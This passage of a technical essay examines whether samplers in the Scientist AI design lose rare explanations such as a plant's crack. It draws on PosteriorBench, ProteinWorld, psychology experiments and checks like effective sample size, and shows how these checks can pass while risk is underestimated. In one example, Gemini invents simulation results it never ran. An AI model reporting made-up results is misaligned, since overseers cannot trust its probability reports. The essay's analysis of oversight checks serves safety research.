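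GFlowRL also limits the correction that any one solution can cause. Without this limit, training became less stable and accuracy fell to 37.0%. But a nearly lost explanation needs a large correction the few times it appears, so the limit could slow its recovery.

A sampler can be diverse and still get the probabilities wrong. One that drew the glitch, the worn part and the crack equally often would be as diverse as possible, but its estimate of the accident risk would be 16.7%, about 18 times too high. A judge who reads 16 solutions also cannot tell whether a rare one is missing, because even a perfect sampler would usually leave the crack out of a sample that small.

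### Comparing samplers with exact draws

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI research lab Transluce, directly measures how faithfully language models sample from a posterior. Suppose a model that is asked what "get sandbagged" means swears in about one reply in 18,000, and a tester wants to see examples of those replies without generating about 18,000 replies for each one. The target is the model's usual distribution of replies, restricted to those with swearing and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is a posterior with the simplest possible likelihood, 1 if the reply contains swearing and 0 if it doesn't.

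To obtain exact draws, Xun and colleagues generated 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts and kept the ones that showed the behaviour. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and limited replies to 50 tokens. They used simple text rules to identify seven behaviours, such as profanity, Chinese characters, the word "goblin" or the same word three times in a row. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with the behaviour's probability ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, and set aside 250 exact draws for each.

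Xun and colleagues scored each sampler by the forward and reverse KL divergence between its successful replies and the exact posterior. A sampler that showed the behaviour in fewer than 10% of its replies instead received the score of a program that always returns the same reply. Because a single impossible reply would make forward KL infinite, they capped each reply's contribution at 50 nats. They measured compute in model calls, where generating, scoring or learning from one reply each counts as one call.

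The cap makes sense for ranking methods, but it limits how well the scores can detect omissions. If a sampler never produced a group of replies with 1.8% of the posterior, this would add at most 0.9 nats to its forward KL, much less than most of the scores.

Some methods added an instruction or shifted the model's internal activity, a technique called steering, without retraining it. These stopped improving after about 100,000 calls, still far from the posterior. Plain fine-tuning, which collects replies that happen to show the behaviour and trains the model on them, kept improving and caught up after about a million calls.

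Earlier training methods, including a version of Hu and colleagues' GFlowNet, learn from samples the model generates during training. None clearly beat plain fine-tuning. At its largest budget, the GFlowNet had a lower average reverse KL than fine-tuning, but by less than one standard error. At about 500,000 calls, fine-tuning averaged 10.0 nats of forward KL and 17.2 of reverse KL, while the GFlowNet averaged 13.5 and 20.5.

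Much of that gap comes from failed runs. The GFlowNet missed the 10% threshold in 10 of its 63 runs, and those 10 account for about 7.9 of its 13.5 nats. At this budget, the earlier training methods failed only on behaviours with probability below 1%, and mostly below one in 10,000. These methods have little to learn from when few or none of their draws succeed, just as a GFlowNet that never draws the crack gets no correction.

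The table gives scores from single runs on five tasks, with forward KL first and reverse KL second. The training methods had their largest budgets. The last column gives the scores of the best of 1,024 candidate instructions, ranked by estimated reverse KL.

| Behaviour | Probability | Fine-tuning | GFlowNet | Selected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dash in a book review | 2.5% | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 16.0 |
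| "Goblin" in a book review | 1 in 9,000 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 7.8 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 11.2 |
| Profanity about "get sandbagged" | 1 in 18,000 | 3.1 / 4.3 | 9.1 / 2.8 | 25.1 / 25.2 |
| ChatGPT in a list of social networks | 1 in 20,000 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 18.2 / 8.6 |
| Profanity about video games | 1 in 56,000 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 7.8 / 2.7 | 20.8 / 18.7 |

The GFlowNet's forward KL is higher than its reverse KL in all five rows. Its replies are realistic, but it produces some realistic replies too rarely. This is the error one would expect from a sampler that learns from its own draws, though five single runs are weak evidence. A forward KL of 9.1 nats means that typical exact replies are about 9,000 times less probable under the sampler than they should be. Over 50 tokens, this is an average shortfall of only about 17% per token.

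A sampler can also produce the right behaviour in the wrong way. In the ChatGPT task, the exact draw that Xun and colleagues print lists ChatGPT among AI tools, as do the replies from fine-tuning and the GFlowNet, but the selected instruction made the model introduce itself as ChatGPT. Similarly, an instruction to consider unlikely causes might make a model list unlikely causes but miss the ones that fit the evidence.

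### Choosing, mixing and composing samplers

Of the main rules compared for selecting an instruction, choosing the one that produced the behaviour most often gave the least faithful replies. On the long-dash task, this rule picked an instruction that produced the behaviour 99% of the time but had a forward KL of 23.0 nats, because the model used the dash in a fixed template. The best rule used an estimate of reverse KL.

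When to stop training matters in a similar way. Hu and colleagues' rule is to keep the saved version of the GFlowNet with the highest average log-score. On 12 tasks, this gave an average forward KL of 25.5 nats. Ranking the same versions by the reverse-KL estimate and checking their success rates reduced it to 10.9 nats.

Mixing up to 16 good instructions lowered forward KL and left reverse KL about the same. On the "get sandbagged" task, forward KL fell from 25.1 to 14.2. Different instructions produce different kinds of replies, so together they cover more of the posterior.

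Xun and colleagues also composed samplers with the original model by blending the two sets of next-token probabilities for the first part of a reply, then having the original model write the rest. On the 21 tasks, this lowered both divergences for every method they composed, and the least faithful samplers generally improved most. Xun and colleagues suggest that those samplers push the model too hard towards the behaviour and so reach only part of the posterior.

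### Rare events come out too rare

The most important result for belief reports is how accurately the samplers estimate small probabilities. Xun and colleagues used each sampler's draws, corrected by importance weights, to estimate how often the original model shows the behaviour. With 960 draws, fine-tuning at its largest budget did best, with estimates off by a factor of about four on average. Composition reduced this factor to about 3.3. Estimates from the best selected instructions and mixtures were typically off by a factor of between 20 and 90.

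The number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is roughly e^(forward KL) divided by the share of draws that show the behaviour. For the GFlowNet on the "get sandbagged" task, that is about 10,000 draws. For samplers that needed no more than 960 draws, the median estimate was only about 7% too low. The other samplers mostly underestimated the probability, and the underestimate grew with the number of draws they needed.

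This is the same kind of error as in the plant. Its size in PosteriorBench does not carry over to a belief report about accidents, but its direction probably does when the sampler has lost dangerous explanations.

Larger models did not remove the problem, at least for methods that need no training. Xun and colleagues tried these methods with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on two tasks each, and the divergences remained high. These models have at least about 30 times as many parameters as the smaller ones. Training was too expensive at that size, so the benchmark did not test whether a larger model would learn a more faithful sampler.

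They also tested the small model on two behaviours that only another language model could recognize, such as claiming to have a physical body. Replies could run to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, even though the behaviours were not especially rare, at about one in 1,200 and one in 4,500. This is partly because KL adds up over the tokens of a reply, so longer replies have larger divergences even when the error per token is the same.

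### From replies to explanations

PosteriorBench may underestimate explanation samplers in one respect. Its methods are told only whether a reply shows the behaviour, so an almost successful reply counts as a failure. An explanation sampler can use a graded score. For example, "something is wrong with the metal" makes the odd reading a little more likely than "nothing is wrong" does, and that difference could guide a network towards the crack. Xun and colleagues deliberately withheld such hints because most behaviours that testers look for are either present or absent.

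The benchmark is too optimistic in another respect, because its most faithful method, fine-tuning on exact draws, will rarely be available for explanations. To get exact draws, a developer would have to simulate causes together with their consequences and keep the cases that match the evidence. This works when the evidence is an odd reading, which one simulated plant in nine would give, but not when it is a page of maintenance records, which almost none would reproduce word for word.

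In the Scientist AI design, an Explainer that proposes the crack too often wastes computing time but does little harm. Proposing it too rarely is more worrying and leads to high forward KL. The GFlowNet's forward KL was higher than its reverse KL in all five printed tasks.

When the evidence is short, the benchmark's recipe could be adapted to test explanations directly. A language model would write a cause and then an instrument reading, and the tester would keep the causes that came before an odd reading, which would be exact draws from the model's own posterior. If the model's probabilities matched the plant's, 50 million attempts would yield about 5.5 million odd readings, including 100,000 with a crack. The tester could then check whether a trained sampler still produced cracks, and how often. The test would not show whether the language model gives each cause the right probability.

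## Does the report depend on which explanations are put to the model?

The report can depend on which explanations are put to the model when the model's probabilities are only approximate. In tests, recent language models that reason before answering can weigh a supplied set of explanations almost exactly if the prompt gives every number they need. These tests hardly measure whether the models can think of the explanations themselves. In experiments with people, estimates shifted when a question listed examples, even though every list ended with "or any other". Language models also give conflicting answers to logically related questions, though the conflicts are small in the best recent models.

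### Weighing explanations that the prompt supplies

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their ProteinWorld environment is an invented science, so models can't rely on memory. Each world has eight protein types and eight numerical attributes, which vary within each type according to stated formulas. The model has to identify an unknown protein by choosing among six experiments. After each result, it gives a probability for every type, and a program calculates the exact posterior from the same information.

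In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, so applying Bayes' rule takes only a short calculation. In the hard version, the attributes depend on each other and the measurements are indirect, so even the reference program has to estimate the posterior by simulation.

Five models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families attempted the simple version without reasoning, giving their probabilities straight away. Over 40 runs each, all five strayed far from the exact posterior after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right protein a probability averaging more than 30 percentage points below the one given by an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three newest models stayed close to the exact posterior however many results they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the exact program. The remaining errors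 were arithmetic slips or answers cut off before the calculation was finished.

Filbry and colleagues also print worked examples with four types of protein. The table gives the missing mass in each.

| Version | Model | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 0.32 |
| Simple | Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | 0.00 |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 0.59 |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.42 |
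| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning and running code | 0.02 |

In the hard example, Gemini recognized that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, so it described one and made up the results. It gave 85% to a type whose correct posterior was 26%. When told not to simulate, it argued from average attribute values that two of the types could not have produced the observations, and gave zero to both, though their correct posteriors were 16% and 26%. A model can therefore wrongly rule out an explanation even when the prompt names it. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct posteriors.

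### Do these tests require models to think of explanations?

ProteinWorld does not test this ability, because the prompt lists every type of protein along with its prior and formulas. For the plant, this would be like giving the model a table of the three explanations with the crack already listed.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, which comes closer to testing this. The model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and it writes its own list of candidates. Each round, it rates how well each candidate fits the answers so far, discards the poor fits and adds new candidates. The reference posterior uses the same list, starts with every animal on it equally likely, and relies on the model's own judgement of what the answers would be for each animal. An animal the model never thought of is missing from both distributions, so it adds nothing to the KL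 divergence between them.

Omissions do affect another of their measures, the probability that the model gives to the right animal, which is zero if the animal isn't on the list. Some of the weaker models finished with an accuracy close to 0% on this task. But failing to think of the animal, choosing questions badly and weighing badly can all lower this measure, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

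### Listing examples changes people's estimates

Psychologists have studied the same two abilities in people. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) points out that people often come close to Bayes' rule when they can see the candidate explanations, but make systematic errors when they have to come up with their own. It suggests that people consider only a small sample of explanations, and that the wording of the question affects where the sampling starts. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) describes four experiments that tested this idea.

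In the first experiment, 59 people imagined that a friend was looking at a scene and named one object in it, such as a pillow. They had 20 seconds to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the scene was to contain an object whose name began with a given letter. Some questions for the letter A gave no examples. Others listed typical objects (an armchair, an alarm clock and an apple) or unlikely ones (an arch, an airplane and artichokes), followed by "or any other object starting with an A". All these questions have the same correct answer.

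Typical examples raised the estimates and unlikely examples lowered them. The table gives the average shift divided by its standard deviation across participants, calculated from the published test statistics. One repeat of the experiment gave participants only five seconds per question, and another had them remember three digits while they answered.

| Condition | Participants analysed | Typical examples | Unlikely examples | Samples in the fitted model |
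|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 59 | +0.59 | −0.65 | 230 |
| 5 seconds | 58 | +0.63 | −0.63 | 170 |
| Remembering digits | 69 | +0.50 | −0.88 | 110 |

The other experiment, with 180 people, used the same examples with different scenes. A crosswalk is typical near a road but not near a sink, and the reverse is true of a coffee maker. Unlikely examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones had no detectable effect. An earlier study by Sloman and colleagues found that typical examples raised estimates for only one ambiguous question. There is therefore stronger evidence that unlikely examples lower estimates than that typical ones raise them.

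### Why an unlikely example lowers the estimate

Dasgupta explains both effects with a short run of Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the sampler proposes switching from its current explanation to another. It always switches if the new explanation is more probable, and otherwise switches with a probability equal to the new explanation's posterior divided by the current one's. Its estimate of a category's probability is the share of steps it spends on explanations in that category. The starting explanation can strongly affect this estimate in a short run, but makes no difference in a very long one.

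Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the plant's sensor is at fault and gives a glitch as an example. A sampler that starts at the glitch accepts a proposed switch to the worn part 21% of the time and to the crack 2% of the time, so it spends most of its early steps on the glitch, which counts towards a sensor fault. If the person gives reversed wiring as the example instead, and this is even less probable than a crack, the sampler starts there and accepts the first alternative proposed. That alternative may well have nothing to do with the sensor, so the estimate for a sensor fault comes out lower.

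A simpler theory is that people just add the listed examples to the ones they had already thought of. This can explain why typical examples raise an estimate, but not why unlikely ones lower it.

The sampling model predicts larger effects when people have less time or attention. The experiments only partly support this prediction. Remembering digits strengthened the effect of unlikely examples but not the effect of typical ones, and the five-second limit did not significantly strengthen either effect overall.

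The downward effect may not carry over to Scientist AI, because the Explainer doesn't have to move between explanations in this way and the Predictor supplies the weights. The influence of the starting point is more likely to carry over, since the Explainer also chooses a small set of statements in response to a question.

### How consistent are language models' probabilities?

Several recent studies tested whether language models give consistent answers to equivalent or logically related questions. They did not vary the examples listed in a question, so they don't show whether models respond to such lists as people do.

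Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events. Some questions described the same event in different words. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Other questions asked about an event and its opposite, or about a series of thresholds. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the cases contained an inconsistency for nearly every combination of model and question type.

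When all the related questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Both models used reasoning in both settings, so reasoning alone did not make them consistent. Seeing their earlier answers helped much more. But if the first answer leaves out the crack, later answers that agree with it will too. Filbry and colleagues also counted every mismatch, however small, so their rates don't show how large the inconsistencies were.

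Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of such inconsistencies in 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that a share's next daily return would be in each of several ranges. In one particularly inconsistent case, the answers were 40.0% for a moderate fall, 38.3% for a moderate rise and 81.7% for either one. The last figure should have been 78.3%, the sum of the first two.

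They measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. This equals the smallest amount by which each probability must be free to change for the whole set to be made consistent. The average ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency about tenfold, and even relevant information, such as a news headline about the company, increased it.

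Words can cause similar problems. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that the percentages 19 models assign to opposite expressions, such as "likely" and "unlikely", don't add up to 100. It notes that this has a different cause from the errors people make when a question splits an event into parts.

### When the direct and averaged answers differ

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) presents the most relevant test for belief reports, designed with Scientist AI in mind. One type of problem describes a pump with one of three faults and gives an inspection log. In separate calls, the model estimates the probability that the pump will fail within 30 days, the probability of each fault, and the probability of failure given each fault. The average of the last set of estimates, weighted by the fault probabilities, should equal the first estimate.

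Potash tested seven recent reasoning models on 90 problems, with some problems given in three wordings. The persistent gap in the table estimates the inconsistency that remains after allowing for changes in wording. It gives more weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
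| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and averaged answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Recent reasoning models are therefore still inconsistent, but the best of them only slightly so. Inconsistency was close to zero for all seven models when the problem was a fully specified calculation about a source or a fault. On problems that linked several claims and described the sources' reliability only in words, it reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

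Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer or shorter, its consistency did not change detectably.

Averaging didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two answers being averaged disagreed strongly, the average was better 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. These models weren't trained to make the two answers agree, so the results don't show how well averaging would work in a trained Predictor.

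Potash supplied the possible explanations and kept only problems in which the explanations and the target had probabilities between 10% and 90%. That range excludes the plant's crack, which has a probability of 1.8%. Haiku's average gap of 0.37 would change a small reported risk by a factor of about 1.4, whereas leaving out the crack lowers the plant's reported risk by a factor of 22.

### How a sincere report can mislead

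Suppose the Explainer proposes the crack only when a question mentions it, and the Predictor's fast answers don't account for cracks. One operator asks how likely an accident is and gets 0.043%. Another asks the same question but adds "for example from a crack", and gets 0.94%. The answers differ because the wording of the question affected which explanations were considered, not because the system tried to please or deceive either operator.

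Different wording can justify a different answer. If operators mention cracks twice as often when a crack exists, the second question is evidence of a crack, and the exact risk rises to about 1.8%. But the exact answer to the first question is still 0.94%, so the first operator got a serious underestimate.

Bengio and colleagues propose that the system could return the Explainer's statements along with its numerical answer, so that people can inspect the argument. This would help an engineer who disagreed with the probability of a worn part, or who already knew that cracks were possible. It would help much less if the reader was relying on the system to think of the causes. The first operator might see "sensor glitch, 83%" and "worn part, 17%", which add up to 100%, so nothing appears to be missing.

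People may also trust such a list too much. Dasgupta reviews evidence that people judge a set of explanations more probable when someone else presents it than when they think of the same ones themselves. In the sampling model, this is because people who search for explanations also come across alternatives, and a reader who is given a finished list skips that search.

Adding a line for "other causes" would not be enough. The lists in Dasgupta's experiments also ended with a general phrase but still changed people's estimates. The line would help only if the system gave it a suitable probability and accident risk. To reproduce the correct report, these would have to be 1.8% and 50%, the crack's own figures.

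### Would penalizing inconsistency bring the crack back?

Bengio and colleagues intend to train the Predictor by removing inconsistencies among its probabilities, which should bring the direct and averaged answers together. This could work if the Predictor still gives the crack a probability of 1.8% when asked about it. Averaging over "crack" and "no crack" would then give an accident risk of 0.94%. That conflicts with the direct answer of 0.043%, so training could correct the direct answer.

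But training has to make that comparison first. If the Explainer proposes only the worn part, the average is 0.174 × 0.002 + 0.826 × 0.0001, or 0.043%. This matches the direct answer, so training has no inconsistency to penalize.

If the Predictor itself gives the crack a probability of nearly zero, even a comparison that includes the crack gives 0.043% both ways. Its answers can then be consistent and still wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give an extreme example of the same problem, a forecaster who is coherent but certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

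Consistency with the data is a stronger safeguard. Before seeing any readings, a Predictor that ignored cracks would expect accidents in 0.028% of cases, a tenth of the true rate of 0.28%. Ten thousand plant records would contain about 28 accidents, but the Predictor would expect about three, so training it to fit the records would favor restoring the crack or some other dangerous cause. The records would show no such mismatch for a kind of accident that has never happened.

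## Can a missing explanation be detected when the right answer is unknown?

Testers can often show that a sampler has lost an explanation even if they don't know the true one, but no finite number of tests can show that nothing is missing. The most common check uses only the sampler's own draws, so a sampler that has lost the crack gets a perfect result. In more useful checks, testers look for explanations without relying on those draws, then count how often the sampler produces them.

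### Importance weights and effective sample size

Calculating an exact importance weight, the target's probability divided by the sampler's, requires the unknown total of all scores, Z. Testers therefore divide the explanation's own score R(x) by the sampler's probability q(x):

w(x) = R(x) / q(x)

The result is Z times the exact weight. Because Z is the same for every draw, it cancels when testers rescale the weights to add up to one. If a few draws have most of the weight, any estimate that uses the weights depends on those few. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures this for n draws:

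ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a single draw has nearly all the weight. Testers often divide it by n, so that its maximum is 1.

Suppose a sampler produces some explanations in exact proportion to their posterior probabilities, which sum to ω, and never produces the others. For the explanations it produces, q(x) = p(x)/ω and R(x) = Z × p(x), so every weight R(x)/q(x) equals Z × ω. With n equal weights c, the effective sample size is (nc)² / (nc²) = n, the highest possible value. This doesn't depend on ω, so the result is the same whether the sampler misses 1% of the posterior probability or 99%.

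A sampler that no longer produces the crack gives both remaining explanations the same weight, 0.109, so it scores 1. A sampler that still produces the crack, but only a third as often as it should, has a theoretical score of 0.976. The worse sampler therefore has the higher effective sample size.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, demonstrated this on a target with eight clusters of points in 16 dimensions. A sampler that copied one cluster scored about 0.99 while missing 87% of the target. Normalizing-flow networks trained with reverse KL reached only two of the eight clusters and missed 78% to 87% of the target, but scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Xu also proved that a sampler whose probabilities are within 1% of an exact partial copy scores at least 0.96, however much of the target it misses.

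The measured score can be perfect even when the theoretical score is low. If a sampler produces the crack once in a million draws, its theoretical score is 0.003, because the rare crack draws have very large weights. But a run of ten thousand draws will almost always contain no crack, so its measured score will be 1.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report and estimate that thousands of publications use it. They point out that it does not depend on which quantity the tester wants to estimate, even though the same draws can estimate one quantity well and another badly. Losing the crack, for example, hardly affects the probability of a sensor fault but ruins the estimate of accident risk. The formula also does not depend on where the draws lie. If a tester replaces weighted draws with equally weighted copies,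 a common step called resampling, the score becomes perfect even if all the copies are of one draw.

More draws help only if there are enough to include the rare explanation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved how many draws it takes to estimate a rare event's probability to within a small relative error. For a single explanation such as the crack, their formula gives about one divided by the sampler's probability of drawing it, or a million draws for the sampler above. With far fewer draws, the estimate is very likely to be too low.

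*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a newer measure for methods that run several samplers at once. It also accounts for where draws come from, by counting how many samplers contribute something different. This could show that five samplers all give sensor glitches as the explanation. But the measure compares only draws the samplers have produced, so it would miss a crack if none of them gave that explanation.

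### Comparing totals

The average importance weight is an estimate of Z, the total of all scores. Each explanation that the sampler can produce adds q(x) × R(x)/q(x), or simply R(x), to the expected average. Explanations that it never produces add nothing. The expected average is therefore Z × (1 − lost support), and

lost support = 1 − (average weight / Z)

Without the crack, the average weight in the plant is 0.109. If a tester knows from another source that Z is 0.111, the formula gives a lost support of 0.018, which is the crack's posterior probability.

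This comparison can't detect misallocated weight. If the sampler produces the crack a third as often as it should, each crack draw gets three times the weight, so the expected average is still 0.111. Xu proved that this holds however badly a sampler divides its draws, as long as it can produce everything in the target. More computation doesn't help, because the expected gap is zero.

To confirm this, Xu built samplers with known faults for the eight-cluster target. The last column shows the result of Xu's own check, which the next part explains.

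| Lost support | Misallocated weight | Effective sample size | Gap in totals | Xu's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.104 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.94 | 0.104 | 0.165 |
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.84 | 0.003 | 0.179 |
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.50 | −0.004 | 0.236 |

The effective sample size detects only misallocated weight and the gap in totals detects only lost support, so using both would in principle cover both kinds of loss. But calculating the gap requires a reliable value for Z. Xu estimated Z with sequential Monte Carlo, which gradually moves a population of points from an easy distribution to the target. With that estimate, comparing the totals found only 0.058 of the 0.104 in the first row. If the method that estimates Z also misses the crack, both totals are 0.109 and nothing appears to be missing.

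Both faults also occur in trained samplers. Xu trained the same kind of network on the same 32-peak target with two settings for limiting the size of updates. With one setting, the network reached only one peak, and with the other it reached all 32 in the wrong proportions. The missing mass was almost the same in both cases, 0.569 and 0.559. These networks don't provide a probability for each draw, so importance weights and the two measures based on them were unavailable.

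### Searching for what the sampler missed

Xu's main argument is that finding a loss is easier than repairing it. A tester needs only one point near each missing peak and an estimate of how much probability the peak holds, whereas a repair means retraining the sampler. The check treats the scores as a landscape and has four steps:

1. Start at many random points and climb uphill from each, using the slope and curvature of the landscape, until the searches reach peaks.
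2. Treat each peak as bell-shaped and estimate its mass from its height and curvature. Divide by the total mass of all the peaks found to get its target share p.
3. Take draws from the sampler and assign each to the nearest peak. The fraction assigned to a peak is its actual share q.
4. Add up p − q over the peaks where p is larger. The result is the estimated missing mass.

If the plant's three explanations were peaks in such a landscape, their target shares would be 0.811, 0.171 and 0.018. Ten thousand draws from the faulty sampler would include none of the crack explanation, so the check would give a missing mass of 0.018.

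Xu compared the check with sequential Monte Carlo on three artificial targets with known answers. Each method's computation is given as a percentage of the computation used to train the sampler, and errors are average errors in the missing mass.

| Target | Cost of check | Error of check | Cost of reference | Error of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clusters, 256 starting points | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
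| Eight clusters, 1,024 starting points | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| 32 peaks | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 281.7% | 0.008 |
| 32 peaks, rotated and stretched | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 281.7% | 0.111 |

The check took much less computation in every case, but an error of 0.018 is as large as the crack's entire posterior probability. Small losses are especially hard to measure because the last step adds up shortfalls without subtracting excesses, so random errors don't cancel. For an eight-cluster sampler with nothing missing, the check gave a loss of 0.098 with 256 starting points and 0.006 with 1,024. The check also takes longer as the number of dimensions grows. It took 19% of the training time at 128 dimensions, and Xu expects it to take as long as training at about 700.

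Xu judges whether a search is complete by comparing its results with those from a quarter of the starting points. The search passes if quadrupling the starting points raises both the number of peaks and their total mass by less than 10%, and if peaks that only one search reached hold less than 5% of the mass. Xu tried this test on 60 configurations, combining the three targets with four search sizes and five random seeds. Sixteen passed, and 15 of those had an error of 0.01 or less. Many of the other 44 were also accurate, so the test is cautious. However, Xu chose the limits by judgement and hasn't shown that they work on other targets.

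The false clearance shows the weakness of this approach. If each search has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a certain peak, 1,024 searches will all miss it about 90% of the time. Both the large and the small search then lack the peak, so the results look stable. The peak can still hold a large share of the target's mass, because a peak's mass doesn't determine how easy it is to find.

This problem occurred in a physical system, a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. The search always found the lowest-energy arrangement, but even with 6,000 starting points it found fewer than 450 arrangements. Moving or rotating the whole cluster doesn't change its energy, which made the mass formula undefined until Xu applied a standard correction from chemical physics. At low temperatures, one arrangement held all the probability, so there were no others that mattered for a sampler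 to miss. At high temperatures, several arrangements mattered, but searches with 500 starting points captured only 3% to 4% of the probability found with 6,000. At an intermediate temperature, they captured 63% on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Xu found no temperature at which the search was reliable and more than one arrangement mattered.

### Why no search can prove that nothing is missing

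Suppose a check has measured the height, slope and curvature of the landscape at a million points, each with limited precision. Somebody could add a narrow peak that holds 99% of the total probability but is so far from these points that none of the measurements would noticeably change. A sampler that matched the original landscape would now miss 99% of the probability, but the check would give the same result as when the sampler missed nothing. Xu proved that such a peak exists for any finite number of measurements, even when the check uses earlier results to choose each new point.

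The proof allows any landscape, but explanations are slightly more constrained. The likelihood of a discrete piece of evidence is never more than one, so an explanation's score can't exceed its prior. A tester who has examined the glitch and the worn part knows that the unexamined explanations have a total prior of 0.005. Even if no one has thought of cracks, the total score of these explanations is therefore at most 0.005, and their total posterior is at most 0.005 / (0.109 + 0.005), or 4.4%.

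The bound becomes useless as evidence accumulates. After ten consecutive odd readings, assuming they are independent given the cause, the glitch and the worn part have a combined score of about one in a hundred million. The unexamined explanations could still score up to 0.005, so the upper bound on their posterior rises above 99.999%. Realistic evidence, such as a page of maintenance records, is far less probable still under any particular explanation. The bound also requires an exact prior that adds up to one, which a trained network may not provide.

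### What would replace peaks in text?

Xu notes that the check doesn't apply to samplers of discrete objects, because these have no curvature. It therefore can't be used for sentences without a substitute for each of its steps.

A search could start with explanations from many different prompts, other language models or lists written by engineers, rather than from random points, and keep any rewording or change of cause that raises the score. These sources would need to be independent of the sampler, or they could miss the same causes the sampler misses.

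The tester would need the total score of all the ways to state one cause, which takes the place of a peak's mass. Xu's estimates of mass are crude but accurate enough on the artificial targets, because an error that affects every peak equally cancels out. Errors are unlikely to cancel as well for sentences, since some causes have many more phrasings than others. Xu's bound guarantees an error below 0.018 only if the estimated masses are within about 0.9% of the right proportions.

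The distance between a draw and a peak would also need a replacement, such as having a person or another model check whether two sentences describe the same cause.

Checking a single suspected cause is much easier than measuring the total loss. If an engineer suggests a crack, the tester can calculate its score, 0.002, and compare it with the glitch's 0.090. An exact sampler would produce about one crack for every 45 glitches. If a thousand draws contain more than 800 glitches and no cracks, the sampler has almost certainly lost the crack or gives it far too little weight. The tester doesn't need to know the total or whether there really is a crack, but does need correct scores, which in Scientist AI would come from the Predictor.

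### The language tests proposed for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues list several tests that developers should run on any working version of the design. The tests are meant to check the assumptions that the Predictor understands statements as intended and that the best explanations of the data usually involve facts about the world, not only what people say. Each test could also reveal some kinds of lost explanations, though that isn't its stated purpose and the 2026 paper reports no results.

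Paraphrase and translation tests check whether a statement keeps the same probability when it is reworded or translated. If the Predictor gives "the weld has cracked" 1.8% and "there is a fracture in the joint" 0.1%, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. The tests can't detect an error if every version gets 0.1%.

Contradiction tests check whether the probabilities of contradictory statements are consistent. For example, the probabilities of "there is a crack" and "there is no crack" should add up to 100%. Entailment tests check whether a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A crack implies that the structure is damaged, so damage must be at least as probable as a crack. These tests can reveal misallocated weight, but a Predictor that gives a crack 0.6% and no crack 99.4% would pass the contradiction test even if 0.6% is far too low.

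A variation on the entailment test could reveal a missing explanation that nobody has named. The tester would ask the Predictor for the probability that something other than the sensor or a worn part caused the reading. If the Predictor gives 1.8% but the Explainer has listed only those two causes, the list is incomplete. This works only if the Predictor still assigns some probability to other causes in general.

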